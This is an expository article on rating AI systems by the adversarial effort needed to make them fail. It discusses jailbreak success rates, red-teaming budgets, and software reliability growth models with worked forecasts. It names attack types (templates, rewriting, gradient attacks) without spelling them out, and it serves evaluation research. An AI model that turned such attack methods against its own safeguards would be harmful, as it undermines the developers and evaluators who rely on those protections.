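# Measuring AI reliability by the adversarial effort needed to find its failures

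## Measuring a system by the effort needed to make it fail

Adversarial effort measures how well an AI system keeps to its rules when somebody is trying to make it break them. An evaluator has people or programs try to get a forbidden output from the system, and records the hours, attempts, computation or money it took to get the first one. Computer security has long used a similar measure, the *work factor*, which is the computational effort an adversary needs to breach a system. Evaluators of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have started to borrow the idea because the figure they usually report doesn't account for effort.

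Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, show how a success rate can omit the attacker's effort, using the example of two models that are each asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes the article on the first attempt, while the other refuses nine times and writes it on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, the attacker's success rate is 100% against both models, even though the second took ten times as many attempts. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, capture this difference by recording which of an attacker's successive strategies is the first to work. For each budget from one to ten strategies, they calculate the share of targets broken within that budget, then add up the ten shares. A model that always fell to the first strategy would score 10, and one that always fell to the tenth would score 1.

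### Failures, faults and attacks

A *failure* is an occasion on which a system does what its specification or policy forbids. The weakness behind it is a *fault*. Engineers of dependable computers have long drawn this distinction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service becomes incorrect, and a fault as its presumed cause, which can lie dormant until something activates it. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) describes a fault as a region in the space of all inputs the system could receive. The system fails whenever an input lands in that region, so one fault can produce any number of failures.

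A *red team* is a group of people or programs that searches for a system's failures. The US military used the term in the 1960s when it modelled Soviet behaviour. For AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws and vulnerabilities. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, meaning its training to refuse certain requests and any filters around it. The failure is the forbidden answer that results, and the fault is whatever in the training or filters let it through.

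The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of targets attacked, that end in a failure under a stated budget. The choice between attempts and targets matters greatly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published rates count targets, so a forbidden request counts as one success if the attacker got an answer to it by whatever rule the study applied. They re-examine a comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and a rival 31% against the same model. The higher-scoring method could pick its best from 392 responses per request, while the rival had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

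A reader also cannot work out the effort an attack needs from its one-attempt success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time on average. If every request has a 20% chance of success, 49 attempts at each will break nearly all of them. But if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate after 49 attempts is still 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an experiment with two Llama 2 chat models. Across most settings for the randomness of the model's answers, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20%, but the rate after 49 attempts rose with randomness because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

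### Three quantities that go by the name of reliability

Somebody who asks how reliable a system is may want to know how often it fails in ordinary use, how much effort a deliberate searcher needs to find one failure, or how many distinct faults remain in it. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose three systems each handle a million requests a day, and a red teamer can try 200 requests an hour.

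| System | Failures in ordinary use | Average search to the first failure | Distinct faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 a day | 50 hours | 1 |
| B | 1 every ten days | half an hour | 3 |
| C | 1 a day | 20 hours | 40 |

System A has a single fault, which one in 10,000 everyday requests triggers. Nothing indicates where the fault is, so a red teamer can do no better than imitate users, and 10,000 requests take 50 hours. A is the hardest of the three systems to attack and by far the worst for its customers. System B almost never fails for its customers because its faults respond to phrasings that ordinary people do not use, but a practised attacker tries those phrasings early. System C does reasonably well on both attack effort and failures in ordinary use, but it would take more repair work. Fixing the first fault that anyone finds leaves C with 39 more, while the same repair leaves A with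 none.

A system's failure rate in ordinary use does not determine how much effort an attacker needs to make it fail, because the inputs are chosen differently. Ordinary inputs follow the system's *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs it meets in practice, while an attacker picks inputs deliberately. A high failure rate in ordinary use limits the effort needed, since an attacker who can recognise a failure can always behave like a user and wait for one, but a low rate does not guarantee that an attack will take much effort. Littlewood and colleagues add that attackers abandon approaches that have failed and invent new ones, so security never has the fixed profile that reliability engineers assume. They also point out that clock time is the wrong measure for deliberate attack, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They use effort instead, which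 includes money, elapsed time and the attacker's skill and experience.

Evaluators can measure on demand how much effort it takes to make a system fail, but no one can do the same for the rate of harm in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks.

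The number of faults is even harder to estimate, and a long list of failures is a poor guide to it. Littlewood and colleagues count only the first breach from each vulnerability, because some vulnerabilities allow many more breaches afterwards for little effort. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that testers on a time limit kept returning to areas where harmful outputs came easily, so harder areas may have gone completely untested. A single search method can also miss faults that another would find. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) proposes measuring how fragile a refusal is by following the branching continuations of a prompt, weighted by the model's own next-word probabilities. Combining a search guided by this measure with a conventional search guided by an automated judge uncovered substantially more jailbreaks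 than either search did alone.

### The constant-hazard model

Going from a handful of timings to a prediction takes some assumption about how failures arrive. The simplest is that each further hour of searching has the same chance of success, however many hours have gone before. Statisticians call the chance of failure at a given moment, for a system that has lasted until then, the *hazard*. A constant hazard gives the exponential model:

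P(no failure by effort t) = exp(−t/m)

Here t is the effort spent, in any unit, and m is the *mean time to failure*, the average effort needed to find the first failure. If m is 10 hours, the system has a 90% chance of lasting through one hour of attack, a 37% chance of lasting through ten and a 5% chance of lasting through thirty. If effort is counted in attempts and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, m is 100 attempts. The system's chance of lasting through 392 attempts is then exp(−392/100), or about 0.02, which matches the earlier 98% success figure for the attack.

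Individual search times vary widely around an average of this kind. When m is 10 hours, one search in twenty ends within 31 minutes and one in twenty takes more than 30 hours. If a second system has an m of 20 hours and an evaluator times one search on each, the weaker system will last longer in a third of such comparisons. When a headline reports a single time for each of two models, the models could be equally strong, or the one with the shorter time could be stronger.

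Many searches stop before they find a failure, usually because the budget has run out. Each of these searches gives a *censored observation*, meaning the evaluator knows that the first failure would have taken more than, say, 20 hours, but not how much more. Suppose three searches find failures at 4, 9 and 15 hours, and two others stop at 20 hours without finding any. Leaving out the two unsuccessful searches gives an average of 9.3 hours, and treating them as failures at 20 hours gives 13.6. Both figures are too low. Under the exponential model, the standard estimate divides the total search time by the number of failures, so 68 hours and three failures give 22.7 hours.

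Censored values are common in the AI literature and easy to misread. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) follows conversations under adversarial pressure for eight rounds. Under some of its statistical models, it reports a median survival of "8.0+" rounds for the low-risk group, against 4.1 to 4.6 for the high-risk group. The plus sign means only that the study stopped after eight rounds. Ehghaghi and colleagues report the computation an attack needs to succeed on half of its requests, and write an infinity sign if the attack did not reach that rate. Their budget was ten queries per request, so an eleventh query might have changed the result.

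It is unclear whether the hazard is constant for deliberate attacks. Littlewood and colleagues find the assumption plausible for accidental failures, where the mix of inputs is stable and one input has little to do with the next. With a deliberate attacker, the hazard will fall if they try their most promising ideas first and then run out of them, but it will rise if they learn from each failed attempt. These two effects may cancel out, but nobody knew in 1993 whether they did, and Littlewood and colleagues call for experiments to find out. They also raise the possibility that some systems would survive unlimited effort, in which case the survival curve levels off above zero and the mean time to failure is infinite.

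The formula depends only on total effort, so it treats a hundred people who each spend an hour the same as one person who spends a hundred hours. Littlewood and colleagues ask whether that is reasonable. It may not be, because the hundred people may all try the same obvious things, while the one person gets to know the system. Any report that adds up the hours of a crowd relies on this equivalence. The exponential model is easiest to justify for an owner who faces many attackers in succession, each of whom gives up fairly soon. It is much harder to justify for a long campaign by a few experts.

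### What a calibrated measure would need

When Avižienis and colleagues set out their definitions in 2004, they noted that there was not yet a consensus on how to measure dependability and security. To be a *calibrated* measure, one whose stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, attack effort would have to meet four requirements.

Measuring a system by the effort needed to make it fail requires a fixed unit of effort. An hour of a specialist's time is not equivalent to an hour of a newcomer's, and a single attempt can take almost no effort or a great deal. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations, which do not depend on the hardware and which a defender can convert into energy or dollars. This measure suits automated attacks but leaves out human skill. For human teams, even basic data on the resources used is often missing. Feffer and colleagues found that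 organisers usually disclosed what they spent on crowdworkers but did not disclose what they spent on experts.

Different attacks would also have to rank two systems in the same order, even if the amounts of effort differ. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a version given extra safety training. Two of their attacks work through ordinary text, one using fixed templates and the other repeated rewriting. Both needed more computation to succeed on half of the requests with the safety-trained version. The template attack needed 24.5 trillion operations, compared with 21.2 trillion on the original, and the rewriting attack needed 44.8 trillion, compared with 31.3 trillion. A third attack, which uses the model's internal gradients, gave the opposite ranking. It succeeded on half of the requests after 189 trillion operations on the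 safety-trained version but never reached that rate on the original. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks would have been confident about which model was safer, but the answer would have depended on which attack they used.

Evaluators need to know the error in the measured search time. Some of it comes from random variation between searches, which running more searches will reduce. More searches won't reduce the error that comes from the judge, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems both truly fail on half of the requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. Counting failures that did not happen will shorten the measured time to first failure, and missing real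 failures will lengthen it.

Finally, predictions must come true as often as stated. If an evaluator gives each of a hundred systems an 80% chance of lasting through 20 hours of attack, about eighty should last. A single test can't show this, so evaluators need a record of forecasts and outcomes. Software engineers have compiled such records for reliability growth models, which predict a program's next failures from the times of its past ones while it is being repaired.

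### Rankings and ratios

A measure that falls short of all this can still be useful if its readers know what kind of number it is. A ranking measure puts systems in order, while a ratio measure also gives meaning to statements such as "twice as hard to break". If the hazard is constant and the attackers are the same, the chance of a breach in any short stretch of attack is the effort spent in that stretch divided by m, so doubling m halves the chance.

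Ehghaghi and colleagues' results for Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models show that one model can be harder to break than another under every attack tested, while how much harder depends on the attack. They compared a version with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, with one of seven billion. All three attacks needed more computation to succeed on half of the requests against the larger model: 20 times as much for the gradient attack, 2.8 times for the templates and 2.5 times for the rewriting attack. Part of any such increase arises because every query to a larger model takes more computation, even when the number of queries stays the same. Calling the larger model "twenty times as robust" would be badly misleading because that figure describes only one attack, and the templates needed the least computation against both versions. The same caution applies to the hours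 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes for its experts' searches. A longer time on a newer model may be good evidence of progress even when the ratio of the two times is not a reliable measure of how much progress was made.

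## Software reliability growth models and how their predictions are checked

Software reliability growth models predict how long a program will take to fail again after programmers repair the fault behind its last failure. This time tends to grow with each repair. Red teaming raises much the same problem. After someone finds a jailbreak and the developer repairs the weakness, both want to know how long the next jailbreak will take to find. Software engineers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, and they have also developed ways to test whether a model's forecasts come true.

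Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, divides a software reliability forecast into three parts: a probability model with unknown parameters, a method for estimating those parameters from the failures so far, and a rule for turning the estimates into a prediction about the next failure. A mistake in any of the three can ruin the forecast, even if the model is plausible.

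### Four models of a program under repair

Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model seems to be the earliest reliability growth model designed for software. In the model, a program starts with N faults. Each fault causes failures at the same average rate φ, independently of the others, and programmers remove it as soon as it causes a failure.

failure rate after k repairs = φ(N − k)

If the program has ten faults and φ is 0.01 per hour, it at first fails once every ten hours on average. Each repair lowers the failure rate by the same 0.01 per hour, so the first takes it from 0.10 to 0.09 and the ninth from 0.02 to 0.01.

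Goel and Okumoto (1979) replaced this staircase with a smooth curve. If M(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, their model is

M(t) = N(1 − exp(−φt))

The *failure intensity*, the expected number of failures per hour at a given moment, is the slope of this curve. It starts at Nφ and decays exponentially. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions, which include instant, perfect repair and a constant failure rate for each fault. Abdel-Ghaly derives the Goel-Okumoto curve from the older Jelinski-Moranda model by treating the initial number of faults as unknown. That number is assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events, with mean N. The number of faults left at time t then also has a Poisson distribution, with mean N exp(−φt), so the chance that none is left is exp(−N exp(−φt)). Since that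 chance is never zero, the next failure may never come, and the mean time to it is infinite.

Musa and Okumoto (1984) dropped the idea of a finite total. Their curve is logarithmic:

M(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λθt)

Here λ is the failure intensity at the start and θ controls how quickly it falls. The intensity after M expected failures is λ exp(−θM), so each failure and repair lowers it by the same percentage, whereas in Jelinski and Moranda's model each repair lowers it by the same amount. Early repairs therefore reduce the intensity much more than late ones. A logarithm grows ever more slowly but without limit, which corresponds to a program with a few faults that testers encounter quickly and an endless supply of rarer ones.

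Littlewood and Verrall (1973) were more doubtful about the repairs. In their model, the waiting time before the i-th failure is exponential, as in the constant-hazard model, but its rate is itself a random draw from a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities. Averaging over the possible rates gives

P(the i-th wait is longer than t) = (ψ(i) / (ψ(i) + t))^α

The parameter α controls how widely the rates vary, and ψ(i) is a function the user chooses, often linear in i. If ψ(i) increases with i, the waits between failures tend to get longer. Any single repair may still make the program worse, because the next rate is a new random draw and can be higher than the last. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) describes the result as a sequence of programs, each produced by trying to fix a fault in the one before.

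### Seven failures, four forecasts

Suppose a searcher finds seven failures, each from a new fault, after a total of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, and then stops. The waits between failures have roughly doubled each time, so the system is getting harder to break. How long would it take to find the next failure?

The usual way to fit these models is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the parameter values that make the observed times most probable. For a model with an expected-failures curve M(t), the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the intensity at each failure, minus M at the end of the search. The seven times add up to 127, so for Goel-Okumoto it is

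ln L = 7 ln(Nφ) − 127φ − N(1 − exp(−64φ))

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives N = 7/(1 − exp(−64φ)). Doing the same for φ, and substituting for N, leaves an equation with one unknown:

7/φ = 127 + 448/(exp(64φ) − 1)

The solution is φ = 0.0462 per hour, which gives N = 7.38. Seven failures have already happened, so the expected number still to come is 0.38. The chance that none is left is exp(−0.38), or 68%.

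For Musa-Okumoto it helps to write b for the product λθ. The log-likelihood is then

ln L = 7 ln λ − Σ ln(1 + bt) − (1/θ) ln(1 + 64b)

where the sum runs over the seven failure times. The same two steps give 1/θ = 7/ln(1 + 64b) and

7 = Σ bt/(1 + bt) + 448b/((1 + 64b) ln(1 + 64b))

This gives b = 0.465, 1/θ = 2.04 and λ = 0.95 per hour. Each failure and repair lowers the intensity by about 39%. The chance of running s more hours without a failure is ((1 + 64b)/(1 + (64 + s)b)) raised to the power 1/θ. This falls to one half when s is 26.7, so the median wait for the next failure is about 27 hours.

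The other two models can be fitted to the same seven times. In Jelinski-Moranda, N must be a whole number of at least seven, and the likelihood is highest at seven, so the best estimate is that the searcher has found every fault. In Littlewood-Verrall with a linear ψ, the likelihood keeps rising as α increases. In the limit, the rates no longer vary randomly, and the average wait grows steadily from one failure to the next. The average wait for the eighth failure is then 16 hours, and the median is 11.

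| Model | Log-likelihood | Forecast for the eighth failure |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | −18.8 | Never: no faults are left |
| Goel-Okumoto | −20.4 | 68% chance of never |
| Musa-Okumoto | −19.3 | Median wait of 27 hours |
| Littlewood-Verrall | −18.9 | Median wait of 11 hours |

The observed times are about three times as probable under Musa-Okumoto as under Goel-Okumoto (a log-likelihood difference of 1.07). That is weak evidence for choosing between them, yet their forecasts differ widely. Over another thousand hours of searching, the expected number of new failures is 0.4 under Goel-Okumoto and 5.7 under Musa-Okumoto. The two models with the highest likelihoods disagree even more, since one predicts no more failures and the other predicts that a new one will probably appear within half a day.

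More careful fitting would not remove the disagreement. Lyu reports the statistician Douglas Miller's result that a single failure history is not enough to distinguish between different types of assumption about how the faults' individual rates arose. Prediction depends mostly on the shape of M(t), and many shapes run close together over the period with data and separate afterwards. One reason the Goel-Okumoto curve so often fits well, according to Lyu, is that it is the first approximation to the true curve for any finite set of faults, whatever their individual rates. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the faults are alike or that their total is as low as the estimate.

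The Jelinski-Moranda result is an example of a known problem. Lyu notes that estimates of the total number of failures are sometimes infinite and sometimes nearly equal to the number already seen, which makes the program look almost finished. *Software models*, which proposes a Bayesian correction to the Jelinski-Moranda estimates, states that the estimate of the total, N, is finite only if a straight line fitted to the waiting times between failures slopes upwards. If the waits are not getting longer, the estimate is infinite, which implies that repairs have no effect.

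Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, studied a related family of curves and found a similar gap between describing a fit and knowing the process behind it. Huynh fitted a curve to 14 days of failures from an IBM program. The curve only bends upwards over those 14 days, but when it is extended to 21 days with no new data, it has a turning point midway through the fifteenth day, after which the predicted failures begin to slow down. A manager could easily mistake that for evidence that the worst was over. Huynh also simulated 200 failure histories whose true shape was close to a boundary between two cases. The statistical procedure settled on a single number of turning points in only 22 of them, and that number was wrong in 11 of the 22.

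### Comparing forecasts with what happened

In February 2025 the software researcher Derek Jones complained on a mailing list that papers on software reliability growth models fit curves to old data and rarely compare the predicted time of the next failure with the actual one. Littlewood (2025) replied in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* that methods for making this comparison had been in print for about forty years. The two main tools are the *u-plot*, which tests whether one model's forecasts are calibrated, and the prequential likelihood ratio, which compares the forecasts of two models.

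To make a u-plot, the evaluator first forecasts when the next failure will happen. After the failure, the evaluator records u, the forecast probability of a failure by that time. Suppose the eighth failure in the example comes after ten more hours. Under the Musa-Okumoto forecast, the chance of a failure within ten hours was 25%, so u is 0.25. If the doubling continues instead and the failure takes 64 more hours, u is 0.75. The evaluator then refits the model with the new failure included and repeats the process for the next one.

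If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the u values should fall below 0.1, half below 0.5, and so on. The u-plot graphs the share of values that fall below each level, and for a calibrated model it stays close to the diagonal. When a model is too optimistic, failures arrive sooner than predicted, the u values bunch near zero, and the plot rises above the diagonal. The Goel-Okumoto forecast in the example is an extreme case. It gives only a 32% chance that another failure will ever occur, so if one does occur, u cannot exceed 0.32.

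The standard test uses the largest vertical gap between the plot and the diagonal, known as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. It needs a fair number of forecasts. With twenty, the test rejects the model at the usual 5% level only if the gap reaches about 0.29, so a model could pass even if events it forecast at 20% happened 45% of the time. Few red-teaming exercises record twenty successive failures of one system and the effort each took.

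A u-plot can look good even when the forecasts are poor, because the errors of a model that is too pessimistic early on and too optimistic later may cancel out. Analysts therefore also use a *y-plot*, which shows whether the u values drift over time.

The *prequential likelihood ratio* (from "predictive" and "sequential"), which the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984, compares two models on the same failures. For each failure, the evaluator takes the probability density that each model's forecast gave to the time the failure happened, and divides one by the other. Multiplying these ratios over many failures shows which model has predicted better. If the eighth failure in the example comes at hour 128, the ratio is about 6 to 1 in favour of Musa-Okumoto, but if it comes at hour 74, the ratio is only 2 to 1. Time without a failure is also evidence. After another thousand hours without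 one, the comparison would favour Goel-Okumoto by about 200 to 1, although those hours would still put only an upper limit on the failure rate.

This comparison differs from the log-likelihoods in the table because each model predicts a failure before being fitted to it. A flexible model can fit past failures well but still forecast badly. The ratio doesn't show whether the better of two models predicts well, so an evaluator also needs the u-plot.

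Evaluators can also use the u-plot to correct a model. Suppose half of the u values from its past forecasts fell below 0.2. Events that the model put at 20% have then happened half the time, so the next time it gives a 20% chance of a failure within five hours, the evaluator can report 50% instead. Doing this at every probability level gives a recalibrated forecast. Littlewood, Brocklehurst, Chan and Snell published the method in 1990, and Brocklehurst and Littlewood (1992), in *New ways to get accurate reliability measures*, present it as a way to get more accurate predictions from an existing model. It works only if the model keeps making the same kind of mistake. If the errors change direction, the correction can make the next forecast worse.

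On real failure data, no model has been dependable across programs. Abdel-Ghaly tried ten models on eighteen records of the times between failures, from sources that included British Aerospace and a large collection by John Musa. Accuracy varied so much between records that Abdel-Ghaly concluded no model could be trusted everywhere. Lyu reports that later comparisons found the same pattern, and that nobody can tell in advance from a program's characteristics which model will suit it. The resulting advice was to run several models on the same program and rely on whichever had been predicting best. Littlewood, who stopped working on growth models many years ago, thought the many new ones since then had brought only very minor gains in accuracy, and agreed with Jones that published failure data remain scarce.

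This record is encouraging for measuring attack effort because it shows that an evaluator can test forecasts of the next failure without knowing the true number of faults, and can sometimes correct them. But a model's calibration applies only to the program and pattern of testing on which it was checked, so evaluators have to establish it again for each new system.

### What the models assume, and what an attacker changes

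Lyu lists the assumptions that most growth models share. The five that matter most here are that testing resembles later use, failures are independent, faults are of similar size, repairs remove faults without adding new ones, and time is a steady measure of how hard the program is tested. Software engineers know that none of these holds exactly. Some fail badly enough to change what a forecast means when there is a deliberate attacker or when a repair consists of retraining a language model.

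A growth model predicts failures under the same kind of use that produced its data. Even ordinary testing may not match how customers use the software. Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) points out that managers probably care more about finding as many faults as possible than about imitating customers, and questions how a model fitted to test results relates to the faults customers encounter. Language models make this harder because people use them in such different ways. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes the operational profile, or pattern of use, in its reliability estimates because the same software can be reliable for one pattern and unreliable for another.

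An attacker has no stable profile to estimate. In the seven-failure example, the Musa-Okumoto intensity has fallen to one failure per 32 hours after 64 hours. If someone then publishes a new type of attack, the next failure may take ten minutes, and no one could have predicted that from the first seven failure times. A fitted curve can at most predict how the same people would do if they kept using the same methods.

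Some evidence from conventional software supports the assumption that failures are independent. Lyu cites Musa's study of failure data from 15 projects, which found no significant correlation between failures. Others disagreed even then, including Ohba, who argued that faults depend on each other through a program's structure. He proposed an S-shaped curve in which discoveries start slowly, speed up and then tail off. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) gives the formula as M(t) = n(1 − (1 + φt) exp(−φt)), where n is the total number of faults.

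Once a jailbreak works, attackers deliberately try variations on it, so their successes come in bursts and depend on each other. The standard remedy is to count only the first failure from each fault. This is usually possible with a conventional program, because a programmer can trace a failure to particular lines of code. With a language model, somebody has to judge whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for wrong answers from language models, groups failures into clusters. Among the models it tested, those with higher error rates tended to have more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86. Clusters are a reasonable substitute for faults, but a different grouping rule would give a different number of clusters and therefore a different growth curve.

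The Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models depend on the assumption that faults are of similar size, meaning that they cause failures about equally often. The Musa-Okumoto and Littlewood-Verrall models do not. Abdel-Ghaly calls the idea that all faults are equal in size extremely implausible. If sizes differ, testers tend to find the large faults first, so later repairs improve reliability less than earlier ones, and a model that treats all faults as equal will be too optimistic.

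Faults in language models seem to vary widely in how often they cause failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats each prompt as having its own probability of producing a failure, and looks for the prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten trials in a row, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 99% chance, so both will often have identical records after ten trials.

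A fault's size also depends on who chooses the inputs. Lyu explains that size combines the number of inputs that trigger the fault with how often those inputs occur. Attackers and customers choose different inputs, so a developer can't use a ranking of faults by size based on customer reports to predict which ones a red team will find first.

Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto both assume that each repair removes one fault and adds none. Suppose a program has 40 faults, each causing a failure once per hundred hours on average. An ordinary repair lowers the failure rate from 0.40 to 0.39 per hour. Retraining a language model changes many parameters at once, so it might remove 30 of the faults and create 5, for a rate of 0.15, or remove 1 and create 20, for a rate of 0.59. Neither outcome fits a model in which faults are only removed, one at a time. It is also hard to tell whether retraining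 worked, because a reported jailbreak may stop working while a reworded version still succeeds.

The Littlewood-Verrall model comes closest to this situation, because it treats every repaired program as a new one whose failure rate is uncertain. But it still needs many repairs to estimate a regular trend in the average wait before a failure. A developer who retrains a model four times a year will have only a few data points, each with different training data and perhaps a different team of attackers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count retraining, policy revisions and stricter controls on what a system may do as repairs. They also hold that evidence about a system expires when the model, its documents or its tools change. Together, these positions leave very little data for a growth model, because each repair creates a new system to which most of the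 old evidence no longer applies.

The same difficulty arises in conventional software that changes constantly. Security researchers have long modelled vulnerability records by assuming a finite stock of faults. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) argues that this assumption suits stable programs but not services with frequent releases, where each update can introduce new weaknesses. It therefore adds a term that refills the stock. With no fixed stock to exhaust, the date of the last failure is no longer meaningful, and the question is whether repairs can keep pace with discoveries.

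In 1975 Musa proposed measuring time by how long the computer spends running the program. Until then, modellers had used calendar time, which could make a program look reliable when nobody was testing it. Lyu describes substantial evidence that running time gives better predictions. Where running time is unavailable, Lyu suggests substitutes such as staff hours or the number of test cases.

No clock is steady in this sense for a human attacker, who may tire or run out of ideas even if the system never improves. If the attacker's useful work per hour falls in proportion to 1/(1 + 0.465t), where t is the number of hours so far, the failures follow exactly the Musa-Okumoto curve from the example. By hour 64, the attacker does about a thirtieth as much useful work per hour as at the start. The developer would see the waits between failures getting longer and might well attribute this to the repairs.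 The failure times alone aren't enough to tell whether the system is improving or the attacker is becoming less effective. An evaluator could find out by bringing in a fresh team of similar skill. If the new team finds its first new failure within an hour, the long waits were due more to the first team than to the system.

### Growth models and AI systems

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 applies these models to AI systems, and no one seems to have published a study that fits one of the four to a language model's successive failures under attack and then tests the fitted model's forecasts. Pan and colleagues suggest reliability growth that accounts for model versions as one direction for future research. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites some related work, including analyses of repeated failures in self-driving cars and a hidden Markov model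 for language models whose reliability depends on memory. A hidden Markov model infers unobserved states from a sequence of outcomes.

The model closest to Musa-Okumoto is in *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), which assumes that, within one area of use, the number of distinct kinds of failure found after T observed failures is at most A + σ ln T, where A and σ are constants for that area. If discoveries are as fast as this limit allows, the number of observed failures must grow by the same factor for each new kind found. With a σ of 2, finding five more kinds would take about twelve times as many observed failures. This would explain why general training brings smaller and smaller gains in reliability once it has dealt with the common failures. But the formula is only an assumed upper limit, so discoveries could slow down sooner. It also uses the number of observed failures where the Musa-Okumoto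 model uses time, so it doesn't predict how many hours the next discovery will take.

A developer can use a growth model without the problem of retraining by keeping one version of an AI model fixed while a red team attacks it, and counting only the first failure from each distinct fault. If the inputs are random and the faults are independent, these first failures follow the same curve as if programmers had repaired each fault immediately, because ignoring a fault after its first failure has the same effect on the data as removing it. The growth model would then forecast how soon this team will find a new fault in this version. The developer could test that forecast with a u-plot before the next round of training if the record includes the effort spent on each search, the searches that found nothing, and the rule for deciding when two failures share a fault.

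## What a search that finds nothing shows about remaining failures

Fitting any of the growth models above requires a series of failures, but many searches find none. The tester then knows only how many trials passed, but can use that number to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, as long as the trials resemble the use the tester wants to make a claim about.

### Three divided by the number of trials

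Suppose each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance that n trials all pass is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 3%, a hundred trials all pass only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees a hundred trials pass without a failure can therefore reject any failure probability above 3% with 95% confidence.

To find the limit for any n, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

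n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

95% upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million requests with 95% confidence takes about 3 million trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, it takes about 4.6 million. If one failure occurs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total with no second failure.

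A red teamer who tries 200 requests an hour would need 15,000 hours, or more than seven working years, to run three million trials. A program that sends 100 requests a second would finish in under nine hours, but a judge would then have to assess three million answers. If the judge misses one failure in five, the tester needs 3.75 million trials. If the judge wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, somebody has to check about 300 harmless answers. A system that only just meets the standard still fails about once a day if it handles a million requests a day.

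The rule does not give the probability that p is below the limit. For that, a tester needs a *prior*, a statement of how likely each value of p was before the test, which Bayes' theorem then updates. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the chance that p is at most b after n clean trials is 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1). This gives almost exactly the same limit as before, with one trial fewer. It also gives the chance that the next m trials will all pass:

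(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After three million clean trials, there is a 50% chance that the next three million will all be clean too. A tester needs about 19 million clean trials before there is a 95% chance that the next million will all be clean.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the right inputs. If a red team makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would raise the limit from 0.1% to 3%. The limit also applies only to prompts chosen the way that team chose them.

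### Testing for very rare failures

In civil aviation, critical equipment is usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for this. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

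Growth models do not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took one program from an experiment in which the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the required level, which it reached after 23 bugs. Finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

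Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives only one input a day in use. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing takes about 1.3 years. Cheap computing has since made such accelerated testing much more common. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that it has shifted the limits, but they point out that it raises other doubts, such as whether the test equipment and the judge of correct answers are completely trustworthy.

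Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They consider a program that has run for a time T without failing, and an observer who started with no opinion about its failure rate. They represent this lack of opinion by treating all rates as equally likely. The chance that the program survives a further time t is then T/(T + t), so it has an even chance of running for another T without failing. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must first see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

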